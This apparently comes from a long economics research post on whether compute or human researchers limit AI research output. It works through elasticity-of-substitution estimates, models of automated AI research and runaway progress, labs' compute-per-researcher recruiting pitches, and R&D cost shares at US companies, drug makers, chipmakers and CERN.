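Since then, the compute wedge may have changed much faster. Anthropic's revenue after partner fees and marketing was about $1.02 per dollar spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and $5.50 a year later. The wedge could also fall again quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own infrastructure comes online. These changes would affect any attempt to extend Whitfill and Wu's estimate past 2024, but not the estimate itself.

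### How large an error a lab would tolerate

A lab has good reason to correct large mistakes in how it divides its budget. With the reader's elasticities and σ equal to 1, a lab with a gap of 9 could get 57% more research for the same money by moving spending from compute to researchers. With a gap of 3.6 it could get 16% more, and with a gap of 2 less than 5% more. A lab could easily overlook a gain of less than 5%, but a lab competing to build the best model should notice a gain of 57%.

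Anthropic has enough cash to hire more researchers without giving up chips. If it got nine times as much research from a dollar spent on researchers as from a dollar spent on chips, it would need a strong reason not to hire many more. I find it more likely that the guessed elasticities are wrong than that hiring costs and similar wedges explain the whole gap, especially since scarce compute pushes in the other direction.

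The incentive to correct mistakes doesn't remove wedges, though. A lab that limits hiring because it can't train people any faster isn't making a mistake, but its staff share will understate researchers' elasticity for as long as the limit lasts. Mistakes can also persist because managers can rarely tell how much research a few more people would add, and because contracts can delay a correction. Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027, but according to Tom's Hardware it can leave its contracts with Google and Amazon only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

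## What the elasticity implies about whether researchers are binding

If recorded prices are close to full costs, spending shares are close to output elasticities. A lab's staff share and σ then determine how much more research it could get from any increase in researchers alone or compute alone.

### Two ceilings on research output

Let sL be the staff share of research spending and sK the compute share, and measure compute K, labour L and research output in multiples of today's amounts. The weight γ in the CES function then equals the compute share:

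F = [sK × K^ρ + sL × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute is fixed, output therefore approaches a ceiling set by the compute term. Likewise, if compute grows without limit while labour is fixed, output approaches a ceiling set by the labour term.

- Unlimited labour with today's compute multiplies output by at most sK^(σ/(σ−1)).
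- Unlimited compute with today's labour multiplies output by at most sL^(σ/(σ−1)).

The table gives both ceilings for two of the staff shares calculated for OpenAI in 2024. The 41% share counts only the research compute OpenAI reported, while the 12% share counts all R&D compute.

| σ | Unlimited labour, staff share 41% | Unlimited labour, staff share 12% | Unlimited compute, staff share 41% | Unlimited compute, staff share 12% |
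|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.14 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.35 | 8.0 | 140 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 35 | 4,800 |
| 0.9 | 115 | 3.2 | 3,100 | 190 million |

How research compute is defined can matter as much as σ. With a σ of 0.7, unlimited labour would more than triple output at the higher staff share but raise it by only about a third at the lower one. A lab with a staff share of 12% would need a σ of about 0.91 to have a labour ceiling of 3.4.

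Compute is the tighter limit at both staff shares, as it is for any σ below 1 when a lab spends less than half its research budget on staff. But researchers would become scarcer relative to compute if labs kept adding chips faster than people. With a σ of 0.7, ten times the compute and no new hiring would raise the output elasticity of researchers from 0.41 to 0.65 at the higher staff share and from 0.12 to 0.27 at the lower one.

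The result can reverse if spending shares differ from output elasticities. Suppose the output elasticity of researchers is 2.5 times that of compute, as a reader of Whitfill and Wu's online draft guessed for Anthropic. With constant returns and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, unlimited researchers could raise output about 19-fold, while unlimited compute could raise it only 2.2-fold, so researchers would be the tighter limit.

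### Factories as a guide to AI research

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between capital and labour in US manufacturing and found that it had been stable since 1970. When they published the paper in *Econometrica* (2021), they reported a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline over time. The figure most often quoted in the AI debate, 0.7, is therefore at the top of the published range.

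Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses the 2014 figure to argue that limited compute would soon stop AI from accelerating its own development. It claims that with a σ of 0.7, the process would end before software became ten times as efficient. It also notes that, of the software fields it compares, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as the essay concedes, it doesn't show how hard they are to replace.

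Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, could not tell where the claim about a tenfold improvement came from. He reconstructed it as a ceiling on the speed of progress, of about six times today's speed if labour and compute have equal weight. But such a ceiling doesn't limit how much software can improve in total. When software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 22 months, and at six times that speed it would take less than four. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore also requires that further ideas very quickly become hard to find.

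Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in factories, partly because firms adapt. Most estimates measure what happens within a year or so, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher. He cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that firms eventually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise a lab's work in days or weeks. This is plausible for planning and coding, but a new way of doing research may need slow experiments to show that it works.

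A lab can also change what it works on. Oberfield and Raval's estimate includes both substitution within plants and shifts of production between plants that use different amounts of capital. An AI lab could similarly move effort from projects that need large experiments to ones that need few, such as improving scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work. Davidson argues that AI needs only one such route to keep improving. If so, σ for the whole lab could be well above σ for a typical project. The sceptic replies that every route may be limited by the same shortage of compute once the easy gains are gone.

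Factory data are also weak evidence about the effect of better workers. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. With a σ of 0.7, that is above the labour ceiling at either of OpenAI's staff shares. The guess could be too high, or 0.7 could be too low. But talent may also make compute more productive, because a better researcher learns more from each experiment. A model that counts talent only as extra labour leaves this out.

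Davidson also argues against low values of σ because they imply that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold with today's compute. He finds this hard to believe, since those researchers could improve every part of the system, stop bad experiments early and run smaller ones. With equal weights, a maximum speedup of at least tenfold requires σ to be at least about 0.77. He thinks the most likely range is 0.83 to 1.

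This argument also depends on the weights. A tenfold ceiling on speed requires a σ of about 0.81 if the staff share is 41%, and about 0.95 if it is 12%. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and considers this position worth exploring. He gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year despite any bottleneck.

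Epoch AI also argues that programming tools had already automated much of research without any dramatic acceleration. That argument was stronger before 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI has made the company's progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, which is more than unlimited labour could achieve with a 12% staff share and a σ of 0.7. But with the 34% share calculated for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, unlimited labour could make progress up to about 2.6 times as fast, so this acceleration doesn't rule out a σ of 0.7. Epoch AI describes its evidence as low in quality and doesn't exclude a σ of 1 or more.

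### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy has the same skills as the original and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

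The interviews took place in March 2024. The table converts the researchers' answers into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

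Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said compute was already the bottleneck because experiments were waiting in a queue. But the researchers also said coding time limits small experiments, so abundant labour would make many more of them possible. They disagreed about how useful these extra experiments would be. Some methods work only at scale. One researcher suggested that training a model on human feedback might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked for GPT-3.

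Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. If progress is proportional to research output and the staff share is 41%, 900 times the labour would produce that range for σ between about 0.57 and 1.04, so the answers mostly imply complements. With a share of 12%, σ would be between about 0.95 and 2, so they mostly imply substitutes. Whether the answers favour complements or substitutes therefore depends on what one counts as research compute.

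The five researchers' answers are weak evidence in any case. Forethought found the researchers through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. They also disagree about whether the speed-up lasts. Researcher 4 expected it to fade after the first few years' worth of progress, as one would expect if labour first used up the gains that need little compute. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

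### When progress would run away

Progress might keep accelerating despite a ceiling on research output at today's level of technology, because each improvement in algorithms changes how much research the next one takes. In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether it does depends on φ, the exponent on the quality of existing algorithms, and λ, the exponent on research effort. Once AI can fully replace researchers, explosive growth requires φ > 1 if σ is below 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1, and φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1.

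Simpler models of the kind Jones introduced in 1995 have no σ because they treat research effort as a single input. They depend instead on the return to research, r = λ / (1 − φ). If r is above 1 and AI supplies all the effort, growth becomes explosive because each improvement speeds up the next. The same condition applies when σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the staff share must exceed 1, so r must be above 2.4 with a staff share of 41% and above 8.3 with a share of 12%.

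Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for several kinds of software. Its best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change. Epoch AI converted gains in playing strength into equivalent computing time and compared them with the number of tests, which gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were above 1, but each is based on counts of authors and a single growth rate.

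An r slightly above 1 would therefore be enough if σ is above 1, but far too low if σ is exactly 1. The chess figure may need less correction for compute than the others, because it measures input in tests, which already use computing time. Epoch AI warns that its simple model overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments matter and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the computing they need.

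The conditions change if better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, as readers of Whitfill and Wu's online draft objected. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, and let K and L be the experiments and AI labour that the lab's chips could supply if A were 1. Ignoring human staff, the speed of improvement is then proportional to

A^φ × F(AK, AL)^λ = A^(φ + λ) × F(K, L)^λ

The second form follows from constant returns to scale. Explosive growth now requires φ + λ to exceed 1 regardless of σ, because neither input stays fixed. The ceilings calculated above would also rise in proportion to A.

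Whitfill and Wu accepted the argument and thought it fairly reasonable to assume that the same progress makes both inputs more efficient. Another commenter was less sure, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI labour mostly involves running them. If σ is below 1, the input that improves more slowly limits progress. Even then, growth can be explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1 for each input separately.

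The objection fails if only frontier experiments count and labs keep enlarging their biggest models. In that case, efficiency gains cancel out and φ alone must exceed 1. Whether the objection holds therefore depends largely on how much labs can learn from small experiments, as does the estimate of σ from lab spending.

### When weights, limits or σ change

All these calculations hold σ and the weights in the CES function constant, but automation can change the weights. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, so the tasks that only people can do matter less. Progress can therefore keep accelerating even though σ between tasks is below 1 and AI never automates every task.

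AI research accelerates on fixed compute if two returns both exceed 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the supply of AI labour from that compute and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on output. Tadepalli estimates the return for AI labour at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and for the human ceiling at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, and the return for AI labour is the lower of the two in 80%. These figures suggest that human researchers probably wouldn't be the lasting constraint, but the model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could lower the 49%.

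Progress could be slow even if labour and compute were both plentiful. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the state of technology limits how much research can happen at once. One reason is that the work is hard to divide and coordinate. Another is that some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run.

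In a CES function with constant returns, doubling both inputs always doubles research output. In Trammell's model it may add almost nothing, so neither researchers nor compute would be binding in the usual sense. What matters is how fast the means of working in parallel improve:

- If they keep pace with research inputs, the conventional results hold.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, progress still explodes, but later.
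- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but such a gain would not remove the limit on how many agents can usefully work together. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing when adding more agents stops helping. Nobody seems to have measured this limit for a whole lab.

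Finally, σ may change with the mix of inputs. A lab with ten times its present labour might easily find useful work for it in designing and checking experiments, but have few such tasks left for the next tenfold increase. Suppose its staff share is 41% and σ is 1 for the first tenfold increase in labour and 0.7 after that. Output would rise 2.6-fold in the first stage, and unlimited further labour could raise it another 3.4-fold, to a ceiling of about 8.8 times its present level. Someone who estimated σ from the first stage alone would conclude that output had no ceiling.

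## Compute per researcher as a recruiting offer

Competition for researchers also gives evidence about how compute and labour work together. Some employers now advertise compute alongside pay, and some researchers have left a lab because they couldn't get enough of it. This suggests that compute makes researchers more productive, and that the two are complements in that sense, but it doesn't follow that σ is below 1.

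### What employers have said

In July 2025 Meta was hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised the group "by far the greatest compute per researcher", according to investingLive's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg*. In an interview reported by Shein (2025) in *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*, he called this an under-reported reason people were excited to join, along with the chance to start from a clean slate. He told investors at Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that recruits would have "unparalleled compute".

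Zuckerberg also used compute to justify high pay. Press reports had put some of Meta's offers at $100m to $200m, figures he said were not accurate by themselves. But in remarks that Siegler quotes, he argued that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do "whatever it takes" to get the best 50 or 70 researchers. Hiring that many at the reported pay would cost $5bn to $14bn. Meta expected capital expenditures of $66bn to $72bn in 2025 alone. If one researcher could make $10bn of compute 1% more useful, the gain would be worth $100m.

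Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer at OpenAI, says candidates there often ask how much "dedicated inference compute" they would get, according to TechSpot's *Tech hiring evolves as candidates ask for AI compute alongside pay and perks*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that an engineer's productivity increasingly depends on it. But inference compute mostly runs agents, whose work counts as labour in the production function. A request for it is therefore a request for assistants, and doesn't bear directly on σ as defined here. A request for chips to train test models would, because those chips are used for experiments.

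The largest figure comes from Pim de Witte, who runs the start-up General Intuition. He claims it spends $10m to $50m a year on chips per researcher, according to Ongig, a company that sells recruiting software. If each researcher there costs $1m a year, researchers would account for only 2% to 9% of combined spending on researchers and chips.

All of these people had something to gain from such statements. Zuckerberg was recruiting and had to defend a very large budget to investors. He was also describing the future, since Prometheus, the first of Meta's giant new clusters, was not due until 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, he had identified compute and talent as Meta's two main shortcomings.

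### What researchers have said

Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, wanted to build AI that understands images better, because Gemini couldn't tell from photographs of a board game who was winning. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), he says he concluded that he couldn't get enough computing power for this at Google and would have to leave. Current and former employees told the newspaper that compute goes mostly to high-priority projects, such as improving Gemini, and that researchers sometimes feel they lose out to paying customers. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for allocating compute to its most important priorities.

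Former employees also said that a meaningful project used to need less compute because the models were smaller. This somewhat supports measuring research compute in frontier experiments.

Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI is harder to interpret. People close to him said that managers had rejected his requests for more compute and staff, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Others said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with his scientific approach. Tworek himself said he left because the company no longer had room for risky fundamental research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Since he reportedly wanted more compute and more staff, his case is weak evidence about which was scarcer.

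Plentiful compute doesn't always keep researchers from leaving. Google lost two prominent researchers in the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic had about a quarter less compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the start-up she co-founded, after it had announced a partnership with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing systems. She cited her health and a wish for a more focused job.

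### Why the offer doesn't imply a σ below 1

Economists use "complements" in two senses. In the first, compute complements researchers if more compute raises a researcher's marginal product. With two inputs and constant returns to scale, this is true whenever the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is finite. The second sense, gross complements, is the one used in the debate about compute bottlenecks, and it also requires σ to be below 1.

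To see why, let C be the amount by which one more unit of compute raises MPL.

1. With constant returns, the elasticity of substitution is σ = (MPK × MPL) / (F × C).
2. Rearranging gives C = (MPK × MPL) / (σ × F). Every term on the right is positive, so C is positive for any finite σ.
3. Multiplying both sides by K / MPL gives the percentage rise in MPL from 1% more compute, which is (MPK × K / F) / σ, or compute's output elasticity divided by σ.

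Under the ideal conditions, compute's output elasticity equals its share of research spending. The elasticity of a researcher's marginal product with respect to compute is therefore that share divided by σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. It falls to zero only if the two are perfect substitutes. So if a recruit correctly believes that more chips would raise their marginal product, this shows only that compute and researchers are not perfect substitutes.

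The size of the effect is much more informative, because it depends on σ. If a lab's compute share stays at 60%, doubling compute multiplies MPL by 2^(0.6/σ). MPL rises by about 81% if σ is 0.7, the figure from American factories, and by 17% if σ is 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute. Holding the share constant is an approximation, because the share changes with the mix of inputs unless σ is 1. The table compares this approximation with the exact CES result, and its last column gives the rise in average research output per researcher.

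| σ | Rise in MPL, compute share held at 60% | Rise in MPL, exact | Rise in output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130% | 104% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 75% | 48% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2.58 | 17% | 19% | 57% |
| Without limit | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The last column shows why it is hard to infer σ from what researchers want. MPL is what the lab would lose if one researcher left and the others took over their chips. But researchers may care more about what they can achieve with their own allocation, since colleagues and future employers will credit them with the results. Extra chips raise that achievement by a similar amount at every σ, so an ambitious researcher would want them even if chips and researchers were perfect substitutes.

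The model also assumes that a lab with half the staff and half the chips would do half the research. Zuckerberg seems to disagree. He told investors that many hundreds or thousands of people can productively improve Meta's advertising system, but that research on superintelligence needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". If he is right, Meta's compute per researcher would be high partly because extra researchers hinder each other.

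### Other reasons to want compute

Researchers may value compute for reasons that have little to do with the production function, such as status. TechSpot describes compute inside the labs as an internal currency, with a hierarchy between teams that have it and teams that wait in the queue. If researchers want compute for status, they want more chips than their peers, and doubling everyone's allocation would not make the job more attractive. Zuckerberg's promise was about rank, but it doesn't show that recruits care about status, because people who wanted compute only for their work would also prefer the lab with the most.

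Freedom to choose projects fits Dai's and Tworek's accounts better. Google DeepMind was one of the two labs with the most compute, so Dai's difficulty was that other people decided how to use it. A researcher may then value a small allocation they control more than a share of a much larger one that managers control. That preference still implies that experiments are useful, but the researcher and the lab disagree about which ones to run.

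Compute can also be a sign of a lab's commitment. Meta was behind its rivals in 2025, and recruits had reason to wonder whether it would give up trying to catch up within three years. Building data centres is harder to reverse than a promise in an offer letter. A cluster that opens in two years should appeal to recruits almost as much as chips they can use now if they mainly want evidence of commitment, but less if they mainly want to be more productive.

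Compute could also partly replace pay. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calls inference a fourth part of engineers' pay, after salary, shares and bonuses. In his example, an engineer who earns $375,000 also gets $100,000 of inference a year, about a fifth of the combined cost. At Meta, though, compute evidently came on top of very high pay.

Extra compute would be an expensive replacement for pay. Suppose a candidate would accept $200,000 less a year in return for another 300 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips would cost $5.3m a year, and the saving on pay would cover only about 4% of that. A lab that makes this offer must want the chips mainly for the research they make possible.

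Such a discount would still make spending shares differ slightly from output elasticities. Compute would effectively be 4% cheaper than its price, and each new hire would cost more than their pay, because hiring them leaves fewer chips for everyone else. At a lab that spends 40% of its research budget on staff, the output elasticity of researchers would be about 0.42 instead of 0.40. This difference is too small to matter compared with the other problems with these shares.

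### Do the offers match real differences?

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of five labs used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, including compute for serving models to users. The table divides the estimates for three of the labs by headcount. Its ranges reflect Epoch AI's 90% intervals for compute but not uncertainty about headcount. OpenAI's headcount, about 4,000, is the one used to calculate its reported average stock-based pay. Anthropic's assumes steady growth from about 1,960 employees in September 2025.

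| Lab | Compute, December 2025 | Staff | H100 equivalents per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | about 4,000 | 440 (310–550) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | about 2,500 | 480 (340–690) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 2,000, for illustration | 500 (300–820) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 5,000, for illustration | 200 (120–330) |

Meta's headcount is the main unknown. Fortune (2025) describes Alexandr Wang, who leads the group, as overseeing thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. To match OpenAI's 440 chips per person, the group could have had no more than about 2,300 people. Dividing the chips among only the group's 70 best researchers would give each about 14,000, but the same method would give OpenAI's top 70 about 25,000 each.

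Excluding the compute used to serve users helps Meta's case, because inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If Meta's group had used all its compute for research and training, it could have had up to about 4,600 people and still matched OpenAI's R&D compute per employee. But Meta's assistant had more than a billion monthly users, so some of the group's compute probably went to serving them.

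At the end of 2025, Meta may have had somewhat more compute per researcher than its rivals, or much less, so there is little support for the promise of "by far the greatest" at that date. The promise might have come true later. At the ratio of chips to power that OpenAI reported, the one-gigawatt Prometheus cluster would hold the equivalent of about 920,000 H100s, which would nearly double the group's compute if the group got all of it. But OpenAI had committed to roughly tripling its spending on compute in 2026.

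### Data on pay and compute

Labs with more compute tend to pay researchers more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts pay for junior research scientists at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which has much less compute. The gap is about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. It could arise because compute makes researchers more valuable to their employers, or because richer labs buy more of everything. Pay also differs between California and China for many other reasons.

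Better comparisons are possible with Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which includes a database of companies' staff and compute and a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. The postings would be far more useful if they listed compute. Peter Gostev of the model-testing start-up Arena has suggested that employers advertise token budgets alongside salary ranges. To help estimate σ, employers would also need to list the compute available for experiments.

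The best data would be competing offers to the same person, including the chips each lab promised and the value of any shares when granted. The candidate's choice would put a price on compute, but that price would also reflect status, freedom and everything else the candidate cares about. The labs' bids would be better evidence about σ, because an employer pays for marginal product. Suppose two labs differ only in that one has twice as much compute per researcher, and each offers the full value of what the candidate would add. If the first offers $600,000, the second should offer about $1.1m if σ is 0.7 but only about $700,000 if σ is 2.58. In practice the second lab only has to beat the first lab's offer, so the gap between actual bids would understate the effect of compute and make σ look higher than it is.

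## Labour and capital in other research-intensive fields

AI labs spend much more on equipment than on pay, which is unusual among employers of researchers. At most US companies that do research and development, staff are by far the largest cost. Some other fields also depend on very expensive equipment, and their budgets help show what we can and can't infer from a low staff share of spending.

### US business R&D

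A common benchmark is that labour makes up about 70% of R&D spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) takes this figure from the US National Science Foundation and uses it as the output elasticity of cognitive labour in research across the whole economy. In the paper's model, making technology progress ten times faster then takes 3.7 times as much cognitive labour as it would if physical inputs didn't matter. Replacing the 70% with the 34% staff share calculated for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 would raise that multiple to about 390.

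The original source supports the 70% figure. The NSF's statistics centre, NCSES, surveys companies every year with the Census Bureau. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* puts the R&D that companies performed in the United States in 2023 at $721.8bn, including work they did for others.

| Type of cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
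| Salaries, wages and benefits | $387.6bn | 54% |
| Share-based pay | $84.7bn | 12% |
| Temporary staff and on-site contractors | $30.6bn | 4% |
| **All labour** | **$502.9bn** | **70%** |
| Materials and supplies | $45.5bn | 6% |
| Depreciation, leases and small equipment | $50.3bn | 7% |
| Purchased services other than R&D | $25.3bn | 4% |
| Royalties and all other costs | $97.7bn | 14% |

When a company buys a long-lived asset for R&D, such as a laboratory building, it counts only the asset's depreciation as R&D expense, not the purchase itself, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024). This hardly affects the benchmark. Companies spent $38.0bn on such assets for R&D in 2023 and recorded $26.6bn of depreciation. Counting the spending instead of the depreciation lowers labour's share only to 69%.

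Labour's measured share depends more on whether one counts the R&D that companies carry out or the R&D that they pay for. Companies paid for $680.8bn of R&D in the United States, of which $45.3bn went to outside organisations. The payers record none of that $45.3bn as labour, so their labour share is 66%. But some of the money pays for the outside organisations' staff. In NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*, labour makes up 61% of the cost of R&D that companies do for others. If the same share applies to the $45.3bn, labour's share of what companies pay for is 70% again.

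The benchmark covers technicians and support staff as well as researchers. They made up about a third of the 2.1 million people companies employed in US R&D. If much of the technicians' work is physical, 70% is too high for the elasticity of cognitive labour, even under the ideal conditions.

The survey has no separate line for compute. A lab's own chips would fall under depreciation, and rented ones probably under leases or purchased services. The average company spent about $103,000 per R&D employee on everything except labour in 2023, while Anthropic's compute costs, including serving, ran at an annual rate of $7.4m per employee in the third quarter of 2026.

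### Pharmaceuticals

Drug companies often pay contract research organisations to run their clinical trials. They record the payment as a purchase, although much of it pays the contractor's doctors, nurses and statisticians. US companies provided $31.0bn of clinical trial services to others worldwide in 2023, more than a quarter of all the R&D they did for others. NCSES flags this figure as a weak estimate because more than half of it is based on adjustments for missing answers.

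The effect on the labour share is clearest at very small firms. NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost* covers companies with one to nine employees in 2023. Those in biotechnology research spent $1.47bn on R&D, including $489m (33%) on their own payroll and $583m (40%) on payments to others for R&D. Equipment and depreciation were only 2%, so expensive machines don't explain the low payroll share.

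At computer systems design firms of the same size, payroll makes up 76% of R&D costs and payments to others make up 5%, according to NCSES figures. If labour accounts for 61% of payments to others in both industries, labour's total share of R&D costs is about 58% in biotechnology and 79% in computer systems design. Counting contractors' staff therefore halves the gap between the two industries.

Computers have taken over some laboratory work in biology. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. But nobody would have paid for those hours, so most of the gain was new output rather than saved labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that laboratory work still reveals details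 important for drug development that AlphaFold doesn't predict.

More staff or equipment can't remove every delay in drug development. A trial has to last long enough for the drug's effects to appear, and regulators then need time as well. The US regulator's outside advisers held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their main trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have contributed to the delay.

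### Semiconductors

Chip research consists of three activities with different costs. Designing a chip takes engineers, specialised software and computers for simulation. Developing a manufacturing process also takes engineers, but they test their changes by running silicon wafers through factory machines. Most of those machines come from separate equipment makers, such as the Dutch company ASML, which have their own research staff.

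Gowder compares types of cost in the NSF data and finds that manufacturers have much higher materials and depreciation costs in R&D, while other companies have much higher share-based pay. A company that only designs chips would probably differ in a similar way from one that also develops ways to make them. Staff would account for a larger share of the design company's R&D costs even if its engineers were no more important to its progress.

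The price of a machine also includes labour. Suppose a chipmaker buys a $200m machine, uses it only for process development and writes it off over five years. It records $40m of depreciation a year, which is the combined pay of about 180 R&D employees at the average in the NSF data. Part of the purchase price paid for the work of the engineers who developed the machine, but the chipmaker's accounts don't show it as labour.

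Better equipment has not made chip research cheaper overall. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that keeping chip density doubling at its historical pace took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They measure effort by dividing R&D spending by the wage of skilled workers, which treats spending on machines as if it were spending on people. The figure is therefore not a count of researchers, though it is often read as one. Total research effort clearly grew, but the estimate doesn't show whether machines replaced some of the engineers who would otherwise have been needed.

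Spending totals also don't measure how long engineers wait for machines. A chipmaker that uses the same machines for development and production faces the same choice as an AI lab with its chips, because any hour a machine is used for research is an hour it can't be used to make products for sale.

### CERN and other shared instruments

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together so that physicists can study the results. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) divides the laboratory's spending into personnel and materials.

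| Activity, 2025 | Personnel | Materials | Personnel share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | CHF 162m | CHF 143m | 53% |
| Experiments and research | CHF 105m | CHF 69m | 60% |
| Infrastructure and services | CHF 279m | CHF 314m | 47% |
| Projects, including upgrades and studies of future colliders | CHF 105m | CHF 222m | 32% |
| All spending | CHF 651m | CHF 748m | 47% |

The personnel share is much lower for building equipment than for running it. It was 30% for the largest project, an upgrade that will let the LHC produce many more collisions. Delays also raised the overall personnel share in 2025. CERN spent CHF 84m less than planned on materials and financial costs, while its personnel spending was almost exactly on budget. If it had spent the planned amount, the personnel share would have been 44%.

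Since 2023 CERN has counted its fellows and graduates as "materials". In 2025 they cost CHF 117m and did the work of about 1,190 full-time employees. Counting them as labour raises labour's share from 47% to 55%. Adding temporary workers and visiting scientists brings it to 58%, and it would be 66% if all spending on service contracts also paid for labour. CERN's theory group needs little equipment, yet staff account for only 45% of its costs, probably because most of its "materials" spending goes on fellows and visitors.

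The budget also leaves out most of the people who use the LHC. CERN had about 50 full-time-equivalent staff working on ATLAS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments. According to the appendices to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025*, 1,200 PhD students worked on it, most of them probably paid by universities. But one can't simply add their pay to CERN's labour costs, because the universities and their funders also pay for much of the detectors.

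The number of PhD students is good evidence about what limits the research. CERN shut down the LHC for maintenance and upgrades from 2019 to 2021. The LHC's detectors recorded no data in that time, but 3,200 to 3,400 PhD students worked on CERN's experiments each year. In 2025 the detectors recorded 252 petabytes, and there were about 3,700 students. The machine clearly hasn't replaced researchers, but their number depends only weakly on how much new data it produces in a given year.

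One reason is that the data remain useful for years. Several of the LHC experiments' main results in 2025 came wholly or partly from collisions recorded by 2018. Progress on those results then depended on analysis by people and computers. Physicists do have to queue for new kinds of data, though. The LHC's first collisions of oxygen and neon nuclei lasted one week in July 2025, and anyone who wanted more had to wait.

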